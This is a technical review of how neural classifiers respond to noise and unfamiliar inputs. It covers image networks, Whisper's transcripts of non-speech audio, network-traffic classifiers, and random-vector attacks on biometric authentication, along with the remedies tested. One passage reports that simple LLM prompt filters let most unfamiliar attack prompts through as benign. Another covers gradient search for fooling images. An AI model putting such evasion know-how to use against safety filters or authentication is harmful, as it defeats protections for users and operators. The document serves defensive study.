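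Training is difficult because an example far from every stored point produces almost no gradient. With γ = 1, a stored point at a distance of 7 contributes a factor of exp(−49), or about 5 × 10^−22, to both the logit and the gradient. Storing every training example also slows each decision as the dataset grows.

Hein and colleagues described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem. Later designs have made progress. For example, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a second network, and the resulting model provably becomes less confident far from the training data.

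### Inputs with a fixed range

Theorem 3.1 requires inputs that can be scaled up without limit, but the pixels of a valid image must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white). In an image of 784 uniformly random pixels, the brightest pixel averages 0.999, so scaling the image up by even 1% would usually push a pixel out of range. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to valid images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge.

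They tested how far their own networks were from the limit. For each of 10,000 images of uniform noise, they searched for the smallest scale α, starting from 1, at which the network reached 99.9% confidence. They then returned the scaled images to the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1, and measured how many the network still classified with more than 95% confidence. SVHN, one of the four training sets, consists of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. The last column is calculated from the probability, 1 − 1/α, that a uniform random value multiplied by α exceeds 1.

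| Training data | Median scale for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% confidence after projection | Values at maximum brightness, at the median scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 33% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 90% |

The projected images are valid inputs without meaningful content, so high confidence on noise doesn't require impossible pixel values. But projection moves an image off its ray, so the theorem doesn't predict this result. Except for the MNIST images, the projected images are also mostly saturated rather than resembling static. The search used the network's own confidence to choose a scale for each image. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a random draw would fool the network. On smoothed noise without scaling, the same networks' mean confidence ranged from 46% to 83%.

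*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger scales by multiplying uniform noise images by 10,000 and giving them to standard networks trained on five image datasets. FPR@95 was between 99.4% and 100%, so a rejection rule based on confidence would have let through nearly all the noise. Moving 10,000 units from a noise image in a random direction gave nearly the same result. No camera could produce such inputs, but the experiment confirms that the limit holds in practice for networks of ordinary size.

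Some security data has no fixed range. A traffic classifier may use a connection's size in bytes or its duration, which engineers normally rescale first. If they divide by the largest value in the training data, a later connection can still exceed 1. For example, if the training maximum is one megabyte, a 26-megabyte transfer enters the network as 26. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't set a limit either. Only clipping, or a function that levels off, keeps every input in a fixed range, so whether the theorem applies to a detector depends on its preprocessing code.

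An input within a fixed range can still become less like the training data, and confidence then often falls. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared eight datasets under shifts such as added noise, rotation and changes of artistic style. They trained a small separate model to tell the training data from the shifted data and measured the difference between the two by its success. As the difference grew, the networks' outputs generally moved towards the single output that would minimise the training loss if the input were ignored. With cross-entropy, that output is the share of each class in the training data.

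Their explanation is that trained weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of features. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that mostly miss those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant offsets determine the output. The supporting theory covers inputs that stop resembling the data but have a length of at most 1, so it doesn't contradict the ray theorem, which covers inputs that become extremely large.

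Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this tendency, including adversarial inputs, and Qadeer and colleagues' MNIST network, which grew more confident with noise, is another. Predictions that move towards the class shares can also still be confident. If 99% of a detector's training traffic was benign, and its predictions on noise returned completely to the class shares, it would label noise "benign" with 0.99 confidence. That would raise no alarm, but the noise would also get past a rule that rejects low-confidence predictions.

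### Normalisation, bounded units and attention

Many current systems use units other than ReLUs, and the ray argument still holds for some of these units. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows that GELU and Swish, two smooth alternatives to the ReLU, behave like it for large inputs. A GELU never differs from a ReLU by more than about 0.17, and finite weights can magnify such differences only by a fixed factor. The logits of a plain GELU network therefore stay within a fixed distance of those of a ReLU network with the same weights, so a lead that grows without limit in the ReLU network also does so in the GELU network.

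The argument does not hold for units that level off, such as tanh and the sigmoid. A tanh unit outputs values between −1 and 1, so a final hidden layer of such units can give one class only a limited lead over another. Confidence along a ray then settles below 1, though it may be very close. For example, with 100 tanh units whose weights for two classes differ by 0.1 each, the lead can reach 10, which gives a confidence of 0.99995.

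Layer normalisation also limits confidence. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and most of the information about size is lost. Rashid and colleagues conclude that this keeps the logits bounded, so the network doesn't reach arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Batch normalisation doesn't bound the logits in this way, because after training it applies the same rescaling, based on statistics from the training data, to every input, however large.

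Ziomek and colleagues prove that, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network bounds the expected output on every possible input. Without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. In their experiments with small ReLU networks, outputs beyond the training data continued along a straight line without normalisation but soon levelled off with it. However, they also prove that no single bound covers all the weights that minimise the training loss, so the guarantee depends on which weights training finds. These results concern the prediction of numbers and do not directly apply to softmax confidence.

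Transformers, the design behind most language models, have residual connections, which means each block adds its output to a running list of values instead of replacing it. A very large value can therefore bypass the normalisation inside the blocks. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) shows that this internal normalisation alone doesn't bound the output, but that a final normalisation just before the output layer does. The paper's transformers were trained to predict the values of polynomials, and their predictions levelled off at fixed limits when the correct values went beyond the range seen in training.

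Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. Naim and colleagues bound the length of a normalised list of d values, and the bound is √d if the layer adds no scaling or offset of its own. Their transformers used 256 values, so the length is at most 16. If the output weights for two classes differ by a vector of length 1, one class's logit can exceed the other's by 16, enough for a confidence of 0.9999999. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) shows that as d grows, the √d factor pushes a softmax applied after layer normalisation towards putting all its probability on one option, unless several options tie. This assumes that the alignment between the weights and the normalised values stays the same.

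The first step of the proof also fails for attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Attention multiplies values by weights that depend on the input, so the network no longer has a single affine map on each of finitely many regions. For text, a ray isn't even defined, because a prompt filter receives tokens (words or word fragments) from a fixed vocabulary, and a sequence of tokens can't be multiplied by a number.

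Theorem 3.1 therefore has no counterpart for a transformer with a final normalisation, or for any classifier whose logits all depend on layer-normalised values, because bounded logits prevent confidence from converging to 1. Theorem 3.2 has no counterpart for these networks either, because neither layer normalisation nor attention makes confidence fall to 1/K far from the data. Their confidence on noise has to be measured.

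## How confident trained networks are on noise

In published tests, ten-class networks with standard training have had a mean confidence on noise as low as 11%, barely above the 10% minimum for ten classes, and as high as 92%. The result depends on the network, its training data and how the noise is generated. Changing just one of these can turn noise from the easiest kind of input to reject into the hardest.

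### The first tests

The digit network was over 50% confident on 98.35% of random images, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that other classifiers were also confident on noise. They gave 1,000 random colour images to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It was over 50% confident on 93.4% of them, and its average confidence on those was 84.4%. Even their linear softmax classifier for digits, which has no hidden layers, had an average confidence of 70.8% on the noise images where it was over 50% confident.

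In the digit test, each noise pixel was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the pixels of a digit image lie between 0 and 1. About half of the noise values were therefore negative and another 16% were above 1, so roughly two-thirds could not occur in a valid image. The size of the input also matters for a ReLU network. As a vector of 784 numbers, each noise image had a length of about √784 = 28, the same as an all-white image, which is the longest valid one. Goodfellow and colleagues expected noise with larger values to receive more confidence, so the 98.35% may overstate the problem for a detector that only receives valid pixels.

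Hendrycks and Gimpel compared classifiers' confidence on noise with their confidence on misclassified real images. Their digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise and 86% on misclassified digits. The gap was wider with CIFAR-100, at 77% for Gaussian noise and 66% for misclassified photographs. Sending low-confidence results to a person for review would therefore catch a larger share of the misclassified images than of the noise.

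Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network also averaged 77% confidence on Gaussian noise, but its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the CIFAR-100 network. This is probably because a network with a hundred classes is less confident on ordinary photographs, so its confidence on them is closer to its confidence on noise.

### Smoothed noise

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* used noise images with only valid pixel values. Half began as training images with their pixels shuffled, and half as uniform random pixels. Hein and colleagues blurred every image with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and varied the filter's width between 1 and 2.5 pixels. They then stretched the contrast so that the values again covered the full range from 0 to 1.

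Shuffling a digit's pixels keeps its mix of black and white but destroys its strokes. Blurring turns fine static into soft patches, which are more like a photograph. Without the stretching, blurring would leave an almost plain grey image. The standard deviation of uniform noise would fall from 0.29 to about 0.08 at the narrowest filter width and 0.03 at the widest.

The table gives the results for networks with standard training. The last column covers real images from other datasets, such as handwritten letters for the digit network.

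| Training data | Mean confidence, ordinary images | Mean confidence, noise | FPR@95, noise | FPR@95, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.3–37.4% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 32.5% | 32.4–35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 66.7–78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 92.8% | 82.7–88.7% |

A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would stop essentially all of this noise on the MNIST network and less than a fifth of it on the CIFAR-10 network. It would let even more through on the CIFAR-100 network, although that network was less confident on noise than the CIFAR-10 one. The CIFAR-100 network was also less confident on ordinary photographs, so the threshold had to be lower to keep 95% of them. Hein and colleagues trained every network with weight decay, which is known to reduce overconfidence, so careless training does not explain these results.

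### Changing one thing at a time

Hein and colleagues' digit network averaged 46.3% on noise and Hendrycks and Gimpel's averaged 91%. The two studies used different noise and different networks, so the comparison can't separate the causes. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, provide cleaner comparisons. They gave the same kinds of noise to two designs of image network, a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet, and trained each design on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. These are the FPR@95 figures for a plain confidence threshold:

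| Network | Training data | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 33.6–40.8% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 59.7–84.9% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 35.0–45.6% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 21.0% | 28.3% | 67.1–79.8% |

When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, 21% of uniform noise images passed with a Wide ResNet and 100% with a DenseNet. The two networks had similar error rates on ordinary photographs, 19.9% and 22.4%, so an accuracy test would have given little warning. Changing the DenseNet's training data from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 made almost as large a difference. The DenseNet's AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs against Gaussian noise was 0.305, which is worse than chance, and a random noise image received more confidence than a random photograph about 70% of the time.

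A single network's confidence also depends on the kind of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 83% confidence on uniform noise, with an AUROC of 0.99, and 91% on Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 0.90. Papers also define Gaussian noise differently. Liang and colleagues drew values from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clipped them to the range from 0 to 1, so about 62% of the values in their images are exactly 0 or 1. Goodfellow and colleagues did not clip their Gaussian images.

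To learn how a detector will respond to a failed sensor, an engineer should therefore test it on output from that sensor. Testing it on uniform random pixels could make it look far more or far less reliable than it would be with the failed sensor.

### A search that starts from noise

Hein and colleagues also searched near each noise image for the image that made the network most confident, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used projected gradient descent, which moves each pixel by 0.0075 in the direction that raises the network's confidence, then pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond its limit. They repeated this 200 times for each image.

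Mean confidence on the adjusted noise reached 100.0% on all four datasets, and FPR@95 was 100%. The digit network's confidence had been enough to screen out the original noise, but every adjusted image passed, even though they still looked nothing like digits. Raising the threshold would not have helped, because the adjusted noise nearly always received higher confidence than real images (AUROC was at most 0.035).

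So a good result on random noise shows how the network handles accidental inputs, but not how it handles inputs chosen by an attacker. The search needs the network's gradients, which an outsider may not have. Someone who can only submit images and read the scores can use trial and error instead, as Nguyen and colleagues did to evolve their fooling images.

### Noise and a single alarm class

Mean confidence and FPR@95 don't measure how often a detector raises false alarms, because a detector with one alarm class reacts only to noise that receives that label. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, nearly half of the false positives on noise fell into a single class, which was fives for the digit network and frogs for the CIFAR-10 network.

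Because of this unevenness, the same fault can have opposite effects in two detectors. Suppose a broken camera sends 25 frames of static per second. If the alarm class behaves like "5" did, about 45% of the frames set off an alarm, or about eleven alarms per second. If it behaves like "8", which the digit network never chose with more than 50% confidence, the detector may raise no alarms. That means less work for the people who answer alarms, but nobody learns from the detector that the camera is broken.

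Finding no false positives in a test is only moderate evidence that there will be none in use. If the true rate of "8" on noise were 0.03%, a test with 10,000 images would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding none. At that rate, a camera that sends 2.16 million frames of static a day would cause about 650 false alarms daily. The CIFAR-10 test had only 1,000 images, so it could have missed a rate ten times as high.

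A label that random noise never triggers can still be easy to reach on purpose. Plain noise never produced a confident "truck" on the CIFAR-10 network, but a single gradient step towards that class succeeded every time.

On adversarial digits that both models got wrong, Goodfellow and colleagues' linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as their maxout network 84.6% of the time. Their explanation is that models trained on the same data come to resemble the same linear classifier. They didn't repeat the comparison with noise. If the explanation holds there too, two detectors trained on the same images could often raise the same false alarm, and requiring them to agree wouldn't prevent it.

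### Image networks in 2026

The problem has not gone away in small image networks. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, measured standard networks as a baseline for a new training method. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 for the other datasets. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing. "Noise" is a set that the paper made with a procedure from 2020, and "searched noise" comes from maximising the network's confidence near random inputs. All the figures are mean confidences:

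| Training data | Ordinary images | Noise | Uniform noise | Searched noise | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 11.0% | 27.2% | 95.1% | 26.6–82.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.0% | 92.4% | 85.8% | 99.8% | 77.9–94.3% |
| SVHN | 98.4% | – | 75.4% | 93.8% | 66.8–75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 85.6% | 87.5% | 98.9% | 77.2–86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 92.2% | 74.8% | 86.5% | 48.3–57.4% |

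The SVHN row has a gap where the paper reports 98.41%, the same value it gives for ordinary house numbers. Several other entries in that line of the paper also repeat the ordinary values, so the 98.41% is probably a copying error.

The CIFAR-100 network was on average more confident on noise than on the photographs it had learned to classify. The noise produced by the search scored lower than plain noise, which suggests that the search started from a different kind of random image or stopped before reaching the worst case. The digit network gave noise almost the lowest confidence possible, whereas the LeNet in Hein and colleagues' test gave it 46.3%. These results differ so much that a single figure for "MNIST and noise" means little.

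These images are at most 32 pixels wide. Tang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's larger photographs, but on real images and not on noise. The older Inception-v4 test, which produced low-confidence "kite" labels, is more reassuring but small, and the CIFAR-100 results show that having many classes doesn't by itself keep confidence low. Little published work has measured whether the large image networks now in use are confident on noise.

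### Speech recognisers

Classifiers for spoken words can make the same mistake as the image networks. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* tested a convolutional network that assigns one-second recordings to one of 30 words. On white noise with values inside the range of the training recordings, the network made many confident predictions. When the range was a million times wider, all its predictions had confidence above 50%, in line with the theorem on scaled inputs.

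Most recent audio work studies systems that transcribe whole sentences, such as OpenAI's Whisper. The correct output for noise is an empty transcript, so *Calm-Whisper* (2025) defines the hallucination rate on non-speech audio as the share of clips for which the system writes any text. This rate counts false positives directly, but it doesn't measure how confident the system was in the words it wrote.

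In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper output text in 40.3% of 301,317 runs on non-speech audio. The rate was higher for both short and long clips. For comparison, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Koenecke and colleagues that about 1% of Whisper transcriptions contain unsupported content.

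*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports a far higher rate, 100%. Every OpenAI version of Whisper wrote words for all 4,421 real clips in which a separate speech detector found no speech. The paper also describes a search that ran one version of Whisper over large audio collections and kept the examples where it failed. If the 4,421 clips came from that search, 100% would overstate the rate for silent or noisy audio in general.

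Speech recognizers other than Whisper also produce text from noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files in a noise collection, FunASR for 29.3%, and a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio for 35.5%. The collection was assembled for the paper, which uses it to promote a competing system, so the exact rates call for some caution.

Some of this audio is not strictly noise. The city sounds in *Calm-Whisper*'s test include air conditioner hum, which is close to noise, and street music, which is unfamiliar input but has plenty of structure. The published rates combine results for both kinds of sound.

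False transcripts are spread as unevenly as the false digits. In the test with 301,317 runs, Whisper produced 41,231 different texts. Only 1,270 of them appeared more than once, but these made up 67% of all the false transcripts. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 53.6% of the false transcripts from one version and 72.1% from another exactly matched a list of stock phrases. Deleting those phrases removes much of the false text, but the paper warns that this works only after something else has established that the clip is blank. The same phrases also appear in transcripts of real speech, just as real fives appear among the digits, so an operator can't simply ignore the outputs that noise favours.

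### Prompt filters and random strings

The recent evidence on text concerns unfamiliar prompts more than noise. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested prompt filters on 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts from sources not used in training. The simplest filters represent a prompt by its words and give rarer words more weight. They confidently labeled 72.2% of the attacks "benign" because words that never appeared in training had almost no effect on the score.

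Such a filter would turn any random string that contains no known word into a list of zeros. It would therefore give all of these strings the same label with the same confidence, flagging either all of them as malicious or none.

Larger filters split text into word fragments, so they still get usable input from random letters. One of these, Mamba-130M, caught 97.5% of the unfamiliar attacks with a precision (the share of flagged prompts that were attacks) of 98.7%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. Its precision looks high only because 97% of the test prompts were attacks.

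There appear to be no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how such filters respond to random strings. Qadeer and colleagues' results for text classifiers date from 2021 and are weak evidence about current filters.

### Is noise still the hard case?

Some standard networks still find noise hard to reject, but unfamiliar inputs close to the training data are hard more consistently. Plain noise was easier to reject than every set of real images for three of Liang and colleagues' four networks, and harder than all of them for the fourth. In Hein and colleagues' results, noise was the easiest input to reject for MNIST, about as hard as the other inputs for SVHN, and the hardest for both CIFAR datasets. The 2026 figures are just as mixed, so it would be misleading to call noise either easy or hard as a rule.

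Mean confidence on noise fell from 46.3% for the 2019 digit network to 11.0% for the 2026 one, while mean confidence on handwritten letters barely changed, from 82.1% to 82.2%. Letters share strokes with digits, and any network that recognizes digits has to respond to strokes. Noise has no such features in common with digits, which is presumably why confidence on it varies so widely between networks and why extra training can lower it more easily.

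The effect of closeness to the training data also appears in text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, then tested it on tweets and blog posts. Its mean confidence was 81% on the tweets, with an AUROC of 0.80. On the blog posts, which are closer in style to newspaper articles, confidence rose to 93% and AUROC fell to 0.61.

Larger networks with more classes have this problem too. Tang and colleagues' ImageNet network had a mean confidence of 36% to 48% on five sets of unfamiliar photographs, compared with 80% on ordinary ones. But a threshold that kept 95% of the ordinary photographs also let through 53% to 72% of the unfamiliar ones.

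## Random and unknown inputs accepted by authentication and traffic classifiers

An authentication system can only accept or reject an input, so every noise input it accepts is a false acceptance. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) measures how often this happens in systems that recognise people by their walk, touch, face or voice.

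### The acceptance region

Suppose an authentication system measures a single feature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. All of the user's samples fall below 0.5 and everyone else's fall above it. A classifier that accepts everything below 0.5 makes no mistakes on either group, but it also accepts half of all numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

With n features on the same scale, every possible feature vector is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The acceptance region of a classifier f is the part of the cube that it accepts:

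A_f = {x in [0, 1]^n : f(x) = accept}

The cube has volume 1, so the volume of A_f is the probability that the classifier accepts a vector drawn uniformly at random. If that volume is p, an attacker who keeps submitting new random vectors needs 1/p attempts on average.

Having many features doesn't necessarily make p tiny, because training doesn't penalise a classifier for accepting the empty space between the user's samples and other people's. Both sets of samples occupy a minute part of the cube. If a user's samples span a share c of the range of each of n features, the box around them has a volume of c^n, which is about 10^−154 for half the range in each of 512 features. For their face data, Zhao and colleagues calculated an average volume of about 6 × 10^−98, so a random vector practically never lands among the user's own samples.

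### Sixteen biometric systems

Zhao and colleagues rebuilt the four kinds of system from public data. Pretrained neural networks supplied the features for faces and voices. For each user, they then trained four classifiers to tell that user from the others:

- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which draws a flat boundary between the two groups
- a radial SVM, whose boundary can curve
- a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees
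- a neural network

They gave every classifier one million uniform random vectors and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects the real user more often. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostor attempts accepted equals the share of real-user attempts rejected. Each cell in the table gives the EER, then the share of random vectors accepted at the same threshold, both averaged over users.

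| Data | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait (30 users, 562 features) | 0.160 / 0.24 | 0.140 / 0.18 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.215 / 0.20 |
| Touch (35 users, 27 features) | 0.325 / 0.49 | 0.265 / 0.41 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.325 / 0.30 |
| Face (100 users, 512 features) | 0.050 / 0.15 | 0.040 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.78 | 0.095 / 0.10 |
| Voice (118 users, 1,024 features) | 0.030 / 0.08 | 0.020 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.115 / 0.08 |

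The acceptance rate for random vectors exceeded the EER in 9 of the 16 configurations: four with linear SVMs, two with radial SVMs, two with random forests and one with a neural network. The most extreme case was the random forest on faces, with a rate of 0.78 against an EER of 0.03. In the neural network case, the two rates were nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.095, so the study is weak evidence that neural networks accept random vectors more readily than they accept strangers. Neural networks still accepted between 8% and 30% of random vectors, whereas the radial SVM accepted 1% or less on faces and voices.

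Raising the threshold reduced the share of random vectors that random forests accepted, probably because each tree is trained on a different part of the data, so their outputs differ in regions with no training data. The share hardly changed for the SVMs and some of the neural networks. On gait data, the neural network still accepted a substantial share of random vectors when the threshold was so strict that it rejected the real user almost every time, so those vectors scored higher than nearly all of the user's own samples. An operator who raised the threshold on such a system would see the false positive rate fall on a test set while the system kept accepting random vectors.

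The training sets may have made the problem look somewhat worse than it would be in a deployed system. Each contained about as many samples from the user as from everyone else combined, which for faces meant only about three images of each of the other people. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more samples from other people might shrink the acceptance region. But they also tested each classifier on strangers whose data had appeared in training, which they expect lowered acceptance.

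### Why some users are easier to impersonate

Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average against the random forest classifier for faces. That holds for a user whose classifier accepts 78% of random vectors, but 78% is an average across users. The average would be the same if 78% of users had classifiers that accepted every random vector and the rest had classifiers that accepted none. An attacker would then succeed on the first attempt against 78% of users and never succeed against the others.

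In the voice results, the acceptance rate varied widely between users. The random forest accepted 1% of random vectors on average, but nearly all of them for one user, about half for another and about 30% for a third. These three alone would bring the average across 118 users to about 1.5%, so the attack must have failed against almost everyone else.

Such differences can arise in a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. For uniform random vectors, the score clusters around its value at the centre of the cube, where every feature is 0.5. With 512 features and weights of equal magnitude m, the standard deviation of the score is m · √(512/12), or about 6.5m. The classifier accepts about 98% of random vectors if the centre scores 13m above the threshold, and about 2% if it scores 13m below. Shifting each feature by 0.025 in the direction of its weight's sign changes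 the score by about 13m. Two users' classifiers could therefore have nearly identical error rates on real samples but very different acceptance regions, depending on which side of the boundary the centre falls.

The size of a user's acceptance region also depends on how much people's samples vary. Zhao and colleagues simulated 50 users with 50 features each and made one user's samples increasingly variable. That user's acceptance region grew until it covered nearly the whole cube of possible inputs, while the error rates on real samples rose only slightly. When they made the other users' samples more variable instead, the region shrank. All four types of classifier behaved this way. If the other users' samples are close together, a classifier can avoid errors by rejecting that small area and accepting everything else.

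Another simulation tested a system that measures the angle between a new sample and the user's average sample. The system accepted almost no random vectors, but its equal error rate was higher than those of the three trained classifiers tested alongside it.

### Random images instead of random features

Most attackers can't submit feature vectors directly, so Zhao and colleagues also generated 100,000 images of random coloured pixels. They passed these through FaceNet, the pretrained network that supplied the face features, and gave the output to the same classifiers.

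| Face system | EER | Random feature vectors accepted | Random images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Radial SVM | 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Random forest | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Neural network | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The random forest was by far the weakest system against random feature vectors but the strongest against random images. The radial SVM did worse against images, going from 1% to 9%. FaceNet maps all the noise images into a box of volume 5 × 10^−390 in feature space, equivalent to spanning 17% of each feature's range. Whether a classifier accepts noise images depends on how it treats that region, and a million uniformly random vectors would almost certainly all fall outside it. An acceptance region measured with random vectors therefore doesn't predict how a system will respond to static from a camera.

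For touch authentication, the random swipes followed a point wandering smoothly across the screen. The neural network accepted 32% of these swipes, the same as its equal error rate (EER) of 0.325 after rounding. The two SVMs accepted 45% and 40%, well above their EERs.

### Who could carry out the attack

The attacker in this study can send data straight to the system's programming interface, bypassing the camera or touchscreen, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. To attack with feature vectors, they must know the target's username, the number of features and the range of each. They need no samples from the target or anyone else.

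An attacker could plausibly inject inputs directly into the classifier, though a well-built system should prevent this. Zhao and colleagues mention a misconfigured online service, Android developer tools that send scripted input to an app, and replacement phone parts that inject touch events as possible routes. ISO/IEC's proposed standard *Biometric data injection attack detection* has separate tests for injection attacks and for presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph or mask up to the sensor. A face detector would probably also stop random images because they contain no face, which is why Zhao and colleagues skipped the step that locates and aligns the face.

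A limit on the number of attempts can protect a classifier much less than it protects a PIN. An attacker with five attempts succeeds 41% of the time against a classifier that accepts 10% of random vectors, compared with 0.05% of the time against a random four-digit PIN.

The same access would let an attacker submit other people's real photographs, which would succeed at about the system's ordinary false positive rate. Noise improves the attacker's chances only where it is accepted more often than that. For the neural network on faces, random vectors and strangers' faces would work about equally well, so the main advantage of noise is that the attacker doesn't have to collect photographs.

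### Adding noise to the training data

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier to reject noise. For each user, they generate as many noise vectors as there are genuine samples and label them "reject". They draw each feature from a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. If the user's average for feature i is μ_i and lies below 0.5, the noise value is

x_i ~ Beta(|0.5 − μ_i| + 0.5, 0.5)

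and if μ_i is above 0.5, they use the mirror image of this curve. The values pile up near the ends of the range, with more of them at the end further from the user. For a user who averages 0.1 on some feature, the noise averages 0.64.

The random forest on faces went from accepting 78% of random vectors to accepting almost none, and its EER stayed at 0.03. The effect on the neural networks was also large:

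| Neural network | Random vectors accepted, before → after | EER, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gait | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.215 → 0.170 |
| Touch | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.325 → 0.375 |
| Face | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.095 → 0.065 |
| Voice | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.115 → 0.090 |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, acceptance after the fix fell below the false positive rate in all but two configurations, although they write that it did so in every one. The linear SVM still accepted 11% of random vectors on the face data, where its false positive rate was 6.5%, and 6% on the voice data, where the rate was 3%.

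The beta noise gave much less protection against raw inputs. The neural network's acceptance of random images fell only from 10% to 6%, and the linear SVM's rose from 12% to 14%, because the beta vectors almost never land in the region where FaceNet places noise. Zhao and colleagues then added features from random images and random swipes to the training data, which cut acceptance of raw noise to 3% or less in all eight systems they tested. However, they trained and tested on the same kinds of noise, and the failure of the beta noise suggests that a different kind of random image might be accepted more often.

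Later work has adopted the attack as a test. *iCTGAN* (2022) applies it to gait authentication, again using a million random vectors and measuring the acceptance region. *GANTouch* (2022) tests each of its touch models with 10,000 uniformly random vectors, and adds a better-informed attacker who draws features from around the population's averages. Each paper covers a single biometric, so neither repeats the face result. Zhao and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Garcia and colleagues, in which random vectors drawn from a normal distribution fooled the system for only one of 16 victims. The choice of noise therefore probably matters as much here as it does for image classifiers.

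### Unknown applications in network traffic

Classifiers of network traffic regularly meet unfamiliar inputs, because people install new applications and attackers invent new attacks.

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a network on the sizes, directions and timing of encrypted packets. They then tested it on 7,509 flows (exchanges of packets between two machines) from Microsoft Teams, the game Teamfight Tactics and the game-streaming service GeForce Now, all absent from training. They applied four rejection rules to the same trained network, each set to keep 95% of the known traffic:

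| Rejection rule | Unknown flows let through (FPR@95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 55.9% | 0.855 |
| Energy score | 36.1% | 0.896 |
| Distance to the nearest class prototype | 35.9% | 0.929 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 32.8% | 0.935 |

A prototype is the average position of a known class in the network's internal features. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how widely each class spreads. These figures are averages over 15 random seeds, and each FPR@95 has a standard deviation of 10 to 12 percentage points.

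In the text, Sharma and colleagues instead report 61% for softmax and 34% for prototype distance. They don't explain why these differ from the 15-seed figures, though the 34% matches the full model's result in a separate experiment that removed parts of the training method. The 15-seed figures are safer to cite because they include a measure of spread. Both pairs rank the two methods in the same order.

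Sharma and colleagues conclude that distance-based rules beat softmax. Their results support a slightly broader conclusion, since the energy score does almost as well without measuring distance. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, so it keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. In this network, that level apparently helped distinguish known applications from unknown ones.

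Sharma and colleagues added several training objectives to pull the known classes apart. Removing all of them lowered the share of unknown flows that passed the prototype rule from 34.1% to 25.2%, although they had expected the objectives to make unknown applications easier to reject. The researchers attribute this to widely separated classes taking up more of the feature space, which makes an unknown flow more likely to land near one of them. The correlation behind this explanation comes from only five versions of the network, which also differed in other ways.

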